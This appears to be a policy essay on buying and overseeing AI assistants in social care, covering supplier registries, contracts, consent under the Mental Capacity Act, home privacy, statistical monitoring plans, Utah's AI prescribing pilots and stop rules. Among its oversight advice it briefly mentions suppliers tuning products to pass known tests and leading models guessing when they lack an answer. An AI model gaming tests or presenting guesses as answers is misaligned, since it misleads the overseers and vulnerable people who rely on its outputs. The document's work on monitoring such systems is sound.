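NHS England announced its registry of AI note-taking suppliers in January 2026 with 19 suppliers (*NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*), and later listed 30 (*Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*). To join, a supplier needs class I medical device status, an assessment against the NHS's criteria for digital technology, and evidence of benefit in the NHS, which can be a case study (*Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*).

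Suppliers on the registry certify themselves, and normally declare their own class I status too. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* explains that officials make only preliminary checks that applications are complete, and that NHS England endorses none of the suppliers. The registry is a useful list of companies to invite to market engagement, but it is not a framework, so each organisation still has to run its own purchase.

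*Choosing and managing software and IT suppliers* (Department of Health and Social Care, September 2026) gives care providers in England practical advice on IT support companies. It distinguishes a promise to respond to a fault from a promise to fix it, and notes that few companies offer the second. The distinction applies equally to AI care assistants, since a supplier that answers the telephone within an hour may still take a week to restore a night monitor. The guidance also warns that an IT company may not help with another company's software, so a care home should establish who to call when it is unclear whether the monitor or the Wi-Fi is at fault.

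In November 2026, the Department for Education and the health department published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, which is non-statutory and aimed mainly at councils. They expect further resources to build on it.

### Small suppliers and small care homes

All these clauses may deter a small company from bidding, and even large contractors object to heavy terms. The General Services Administration rewrote its draft clause after substantial industry pushback. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June version protected trade secrets, capped what suppliers would owe for decommissioning a system, and gave them written notice and a chance to correct a fault before termination. It also applied only where a language model processes government data, although PilieroMazza, another law firm, calls the duties within that scope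 far more detailed.

Small suppliers deserve similar concessions on trade secrets and time to correct faults. They shouldn't get concessions on emergencies, because a missed stroke is just as serious when the supplier is small. The contract can also be shorter for simpler products. *The Mid-Tier Contract* describes how UK government buyers already choose between contracts ranging from a short form for less complex, low-value purchases to much longer ones. A tool that drafts meeting minutes may need only the clauses on recordings, notice and exit.

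For a small care provider, the cost of testing is a bigger obstacle than the length of the contract. A home with 20 residents would pay £6,000 a year for licences at £300 each. Testing four updates a year at £2,000 each would cost £8,000, more than the licences. If 50 homes shared the tests, each would pay £160 a year.

Joint purchasing is therefore the best answer to much of this objection. One council or regional body could negotiate the contract, commission the tests and let care homes buy on the same terms. A bad update could affect every buyer at once, so the supplier should release new versions to one area first. A single large contract could also drive out smaller competitors. Winson quotes a call for councils to foster competition and prevent further dominance by a handful of global companies. Appointing two suppliers would help protect competition and give buyers an alternative if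 one supplier closed.

Some of the groundwork has begun in England. MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026) announced funding for a standard template for councils to assess any AI tool and for a larger network in which they can collaborate. The Social Care Institute for Excellence's *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026) describes new quarterly sessions where councils can raise problems and share practice. Either group could maintain a common set of clauses and record which suppliers have accepted each one.

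Care providers need this help too. *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) reports that a charity called in October for more support to help them use AI safely. The Nuffield Trust's *Clear the fog* suggests that national guidance or supplier registries would help providers with little capacity for procurement. A registry would help most if it listed each product's current version and latest independent test results, and removed products that failed. If suppliers certified their own products, the list could easily give a busy manager false confidence.

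Until such a registry exists, a care home buying alone should insist above all on a monthly contract that lets it leave after any model replacement, with its data and without a penalty. Such a contract gives a manager with no lawyer or data analyst some real power over the supplier.

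## Introducing the assistant and monitoring it in use

The person who will live with the assistant hasn't signed the contract for it, so someone has to explain the assistant to them, find out whether they want it, and keep checking that it is safe and useful. Health services often neglect the explanation. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey, 81% of physicians said they used AI in their work, yet only 9% of adults aged 50 and over told AARP that a provider had ever explained AI's part in their care. Some of the rest may have forgotten an explanation or had a doctor who doesn't use AI, but that probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

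### Asking the person

A care worker who knows the person should explain the assistant with the device in the room. For the companion described earlier, the worker could say something like this:

> This is a machine, and it can be wrong, so ask your nurse or pharmacist about tablets. It keeps what you say for 12 months, and staff read a few conversations to check that it is safe. If you mention a fall or chest pain, it calls the centre. The company will change it from time to time. You can switch it off whenever you like. If you don't want it, a volunteer will telephone you instead, and your home visits will stay the same.

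Councils and suppliers told Lacey they were concerned that consent may mean little when people rely on a service or don't understand what the AI is doing. A woman who fears losing her home visits will probably agree to anything the council suggests. Before it enrols anyone, the council should therefore decide what care people will get if they refuse, and write this into their care plans. It should also count refusals, because if it offers an AI companion to 400 people and nobody refuses, the most likely explanation is that they didn't feel free to.

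A signature doesn't show that someone has understood, so the worker can ask them to describe the device in their own words, and again after two weeks, when they have some experience of it.

Under data protection law, consent is only one of the legal grounds for using personal data. A council may be able to rely on its public duties instead, and Lacey found that councils took different approaches. But having a legal ground to process a care assessment doesn't entitle a council to put a microphone in someone's kitchen against their wishes.

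### When someone may be unable to decide

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 covers people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. It presumes that a person can make their own decisions. Anyone who doubts this has to assess whether the person can make the particular decision at the time it needs to be made. A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. A diagnosis of dementia doesn't by itself show that someone lacks capacity, and neither does a choice that others think unwise.

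Suppose a council offers an AI companion to a man with early dementia. At ten in the morning he can explain that it is a machine that records him, but by late afternoon he thinks its voice is his brother's. The Act requires staff to take all practicable steps to help him decide, so the worker should ask him in the morning, with his hearing aids in. If he agrees, his consent doesn't justify leaving the device on in the evening when it frightens him, so they could agree that it switches off at four.

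If he can't decide even at his best time of day, the people responsible for his care must decide in his best interests. They have to take into account his past and present wishes, feelings and values, consult those close to him where practicable, and consider less restrictive options. A bed sensor, for example, may protect him from falls without a camera in his bedroom. If he gave his daughter a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare that covers the decision, she decides in his best interests. Without that power or a court appointment, she can't consent for him, though staff should normally consult her. Close monitoring can also be part of an arrangement that deprives someone of their liberty, and such an arrangement needs separate legal authorisation.

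A person's capacity can decline after enrolment while the device remains in place. The council should repeat these questions at least every six months and whenever an update changes what the companion records or whom it can contact.

Lacey found no agreement on whether staff should use AI to record or summarise capacity assessments. I think they should not use it for either purpose for now. A summary can easily turn a long silence and a prompted "yes" into fluent agreement, and the silence and the prompting may decide the assessment.

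### Privacy at home

A companion in a kitchen also records people who never enrolled, such as a husband, a visiting friend or a care worker. It needs a physical switch for the microphone and a light that shows when it is listening. Lonely users may confide in the device because they think nobody else will hear, so they should know beforehand what will prompt it to contact someone. *Deploying Emotionally Intelligent AI Companions in Elder Care*, by the American law firm Hinshaw, accepts that companions may pass signs of distress or withdrawal to staff under preset rules, but not that they should assess health independently.

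Families also install devices themselves, and practitioners told Lacey they may need clearer guidance on this, particularly on cameras. If a mother has capacity, she decides whether to have a camera in her flat, even if her son is worried. If she lacks capacity, his worry still doesn't determine what is in her best interests. The care agency should record that the camera exists, tell its workers about it, and agree in writing who responds to its alerts, because the son and the agency may each assume that the other is watching at night.

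In the United States, an assistant may also fall outside the main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). HIPAA applies to most healthcare providers, to health insurers and to companies that handle data for them. It doesn't apply to many of the health apps and services older adults use, according to AARP's policy institute, cited in Open Minds' *Use Of AI In Long-Term Care Settings Raises Concerns*. The same companion could therefore come under HIPAA if a hospital supplies it to a patient, but not if the patient's daughter buys it.

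A public buyer can fill much of this gap by contract. Utah did so when it let the company Doctronic test an AI that renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to follow data security policies written for government bodies and bars it from selling users' data or using it for advertising, even with names removed.

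### A monitoring plan

Manufacturers of medical devices must monitor them for harm, but this duty does not cover many assistants, so the buyer needs its own monitoring plan. The table shows a suggested plan for 400 companions.

| Check | When | Who does it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Before each update | An independent assessor | Anything outside the test cases |
| Random sample of conversations | Weekly | A trained reviewer who doesn't work for the supplier | Rare dangers |
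| Every alert, complaint and reported incident | Daily | The coordinator | Harm that nobody noticed |
| Loneliness and care-related quality of life, including for people who stopped | Every six months | An interviewer | Small changes |
| Results by user group | Quarterly | A council analyst | Differences in very small groups |

The regression test needs some cases that the supplier never sees, because a supplier can adjust a product to pass a known test. After every incident, the assessor should add a similar case to the test. Even with a strict pass mark, a version that falls short of the standard may pass by chance. If the pass mark is 98 correct responses to 100 staged emergencies, a version that responds correctly to only 95% of such emergencies still has about a 12% chance of passing.

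Monitoring results by group requires reviewing extra conversations. Suppose 5% of users speak English as a second language, and the error rate in their conversations rises from 1% to 3%. A weekly random sample of 200 includes about ten of their conversations, so the expected number of errors in the sample rises only from 2 to 2.2. Checking another 40 of their conversations each week would give 650 over a quarter, with about 20 errors at the 3% rate, compared with six or seven at 1%. English councils have a legal reason to check for these differences, since the UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* says automated outputs should comply with the Equality Act 2010 and the public sector equality duty.

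People also need a way to complain that doesn't depend on the device or its maker. Utah requires Doctronic to tell users, before they start, how to complain to the state. A housebound user may find it easier to tell a care worker, so care workers should have a simple form for complaints and be required to pass them on. Each complaint record should include the date and the version of the assistant in use.

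### What a weekly sample can show

Suppose a reviewer checks 300 conversations and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 100. When a check finds no errors, dividing three by the number of items checked gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

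Weekly monitoring needs an alarm level. Suppose that about 1% of conversations normally contain an error that a nurse would want to correct, and that the reviewer checks 200 a week. The reviewer will find two errors in an average week, but more in some weeks by chance. An alarm set at six or more errors will go off by mistake about once every 60 weeks. If the error rate rises to 3%, the alarm has about a 56% chance of going off each week, so it will detect the rise in about two weeks on average.

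| Checked each week | Alarm level | False alarm at 1% | Average wait at 2% | Average wait at 3% | Staff time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 errors | Once in about 60 weeks | 5 weeks | 2 weeks | 10 hours |
| 50 | 3 errors | Once in about 70 weeks | 13 weeks | 5 weeks | 2½ hours |

These figures assume that the sample is random, the reviewer spots every error, the error rate is stable between changes, and errors occur independently. A single user whose accent confuses the software could produce six errors, so the reviewer should sample no more than one conversation per user each week.

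Ten hours of checking a week at £50 an hour costs £26,000 a year, or £65 for each of 400 users. The earlier calculation included £25 per user for monitoring, and the extra £40 would cut the companion's net benefit from £50 to £10, before any loss from bad updates. Checking 50 conversations costs about £16 per user. Ten councils with the same version and configuration could share a sample of 200 for £6.50 per user. They would spend less than if each checked 50 and would find a problem they all have sooner, but they would be slow to find a fault in one council's call centre.

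Note-taking tools take longer to check, because a reviewer can only find an omission by comparing the note with the recording or transcript. Checking 200 notes at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours.

A random sample is also likely to miss rare dangers. If 400 people each have five conversations a day, they have 14,000 a week. The one-in-5,000 fault described earlier would occur nearly three times a week, but a weekly sample of 200 would include an example only about once in 25 weeks. The reviewer should therefore also search for conversations about tablets, falls and pain. Even random checking intrudes on people's privacy, since a reviewer who reads 200 conversations a week will read one from each user every two weeks on average.

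### How close review can taper

A new assistant needs more checking than this at first. A Utah pilot that began in October 2026 shows one way to reduce checking gradually. In the pilot, Nolla Health's app examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes creams and gels for acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review prescriptions after they are issued, up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

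Other accounts differ on the details. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that reviews in that stage are daily. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a process that is more demanding in some ways. Two independent physicians approve each prescription in the first stage. The company can apply to move on only if, across hundreds of cases, physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no "hard stops", the rules that exclude patients such as pregnant women. The later stages involve weekly reviews and then monthly audits of at least 10% of cases.

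The state's version is better because it makes lighter review depend on results. A patient count alone guarantees little, because an AI that makes a serious error in 1% of cases has about a 37% chance of making none in the first 100. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do lasting harm, but not for an assistant that decides whether to call an ambulance.

Utah also pauses the AI's independent prescribing and restores full physician review after a severe adverse event, which must be reported to regulators within 24 hours. A council should do the same, and should return to close review after a major update to the AI.

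Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic shows why review should be reduced separately for each task. The AI was due to move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. The state changed this to 250 within each group of medicines, so a good record with blood pressure tablets no longer counts towards lighter review of antidepressants. For a companion, the council could set a separate threshold for each language and each major feature.

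Nobody can approve everything an AI companion says before it says it. The nearest equivalent is to begin with staged conversations, then read all of a few users' conversations soon after they happen. Ten users would produce about 350 conversations a week, which would take more than 17 hours to read, so the first group has to be small.

The reviewers should also be independent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in early results, but the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. Utah has begun an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported in an early update that there had been no serious safety incidents, but that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers who tried to break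 the system found potential vulnerabilities, which a review of ordinary requests could easily miss.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state declined to suspend the pilot, partly because physicians were still overseeing it, as the law firm Hooper Lundy explains. This oversight is a fair defence of the first stage, but it doesn't show that the later stages will be safe.

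### The limits of human and AI reviewers

AARP calls human oversight of AI in long-term care "not optional", but in practice it is often unclear what that oversight involves. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils about transcription tools and found that their views varied widely on accuracy and on who was responsible for oversight. Lacey's contributors also worried that newly qualified staff would rely on AI before learning to record and analyse cases themselves, which would leave them poorly equipped to check it.

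A busy worker who has read 99 good notes will probably read the hundredth less carefully. The council can measure this by planting known errors, such as a missing allergy, in the review sample and counting how many the reviewer finds. It should tell reviewers about this and keep the altered notes out of people's real records. If reviewers find only 60% of errors, the alarm at six takes more than six weeks on average, instead of two, to detect a rise to 3%.

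Another AI model can read every conversation, which no council could afford to pay people to do. Evidence from 2025 suggests such models can be useful. Emma Croxford and colleagues had a language model score AI summaries of patients' records, which took about 22 seconds per summary. Its scores agreed closely with human evaluators' scores, with a correlation of about 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI reported the same year that its GPT-4.1 model, when grading answers to health questions, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Neither study tested a reviewer on months of conversation with frail people, and close agreement on average scores doesn't show that a model would catch a rare, dangerous omission.

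Newer models are much more capable, but in the late-2026 tests described earlier, some of the leading ones often guessed when they lacked the answer. This is only indirect evidence about how well they review conversations, but it is a good reason to test the exact model and instructions on local conversations that people have already marked, and to repeat the test when either changes. A reviewing model from the same developer as the assistant may also miss the kinds of errors the assistant makes.

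In an invented example, an AI reviewer reads all 14,000 weekly conversations, 1% of which contain errors. It flags 80% of the conversations with errors (112) and misses the other 28. It also wrongly flags 2% of the good conversations (277). Checking all 389 flags would take a person more than 19 hours and find 112 errors, while checking a random sample of 200 conversations would find about two. If the council can't spare that much staff time, staff can start with the flags about emergencies and medicines.

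The council still needs people to check a random sample of conversations, including ones the AI reviewer passed, because flags can't show what it missed. If an update makes the assistant and the reviewer worse in the same way, the number of flags may even fall.

### When to stop

A council should write its stop rules before the first installation, while no one's reputation depends on the assistant succeeding. It would need to adjust the numbers in this example to suit the product.

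| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new version fails the regression test | Don't release it |
| The assistant misses an emergency or gives dangerous advice | Switch off the affected feature that day and search for similar cases |
| The weekly sample contains six or more errors | Check another 200 within two days; if they confirm the rise, restore the previous version |
| One group has clearly worse results | Pause enrolment for that group and add human checks |
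| Private recordings leak | Disconnect the device from the servers until the supplier fixes the cause |
| The agreed evaluation finds no worthwhile benefit | End the programme gradually |

If the contract gives the council the right to reverse an update, someone must be responsible for using it. The council should name one person with the authority and the password to switch the assistant off, and a deputy for nights and holidays. Both should be able to act without a committee's permission or the supplier's help. They should practise switching it off at least once a year, preferably outside working hours.

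Switching off an assistant can also be dangerous. If a care home turns off its night monitor, staff have to resume their rounds at once, so the manager needs to know who will do them.

### Taking a companion away

Someone who has talked to a companion every day for two years may grieve when the council withdraws it. If the reason is cost or a lack of measured benefit, the council has time to do this kindly. A person the user knows should tell them several weeks ahead, explain that they did nothing wrong, and ask what they will miss. A user who will miss a morning chat needs a different replacement from one who mainly used the companion for appointment reminders.

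Calls or visits should begin before the companion is withdrawn, so that the user isn't left without a routine. The worker can let the user choose the last day. If the companion is safe, the user might take over the subscription if they can afford it. Someone with dementia may keep asking where the companion has gone, so staff should agree on a short, truthful answer. I would also stop the supplier from scripting a farewell in which the companion claims to be sad, since that could make a lonely person feel guilty.

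If a fault is dangerous, there is no time for this. Calling all 400 users for 15 minutes each would take 100 hours, so the council should keep a list of those who live alone and have no other daily contact. If there are 60 of them, two people could call them all in about a day. The others can get a short message first and a call later that week. Staff should contact everyone again after a month, because some people will say on the first day that they are fine when they are not.
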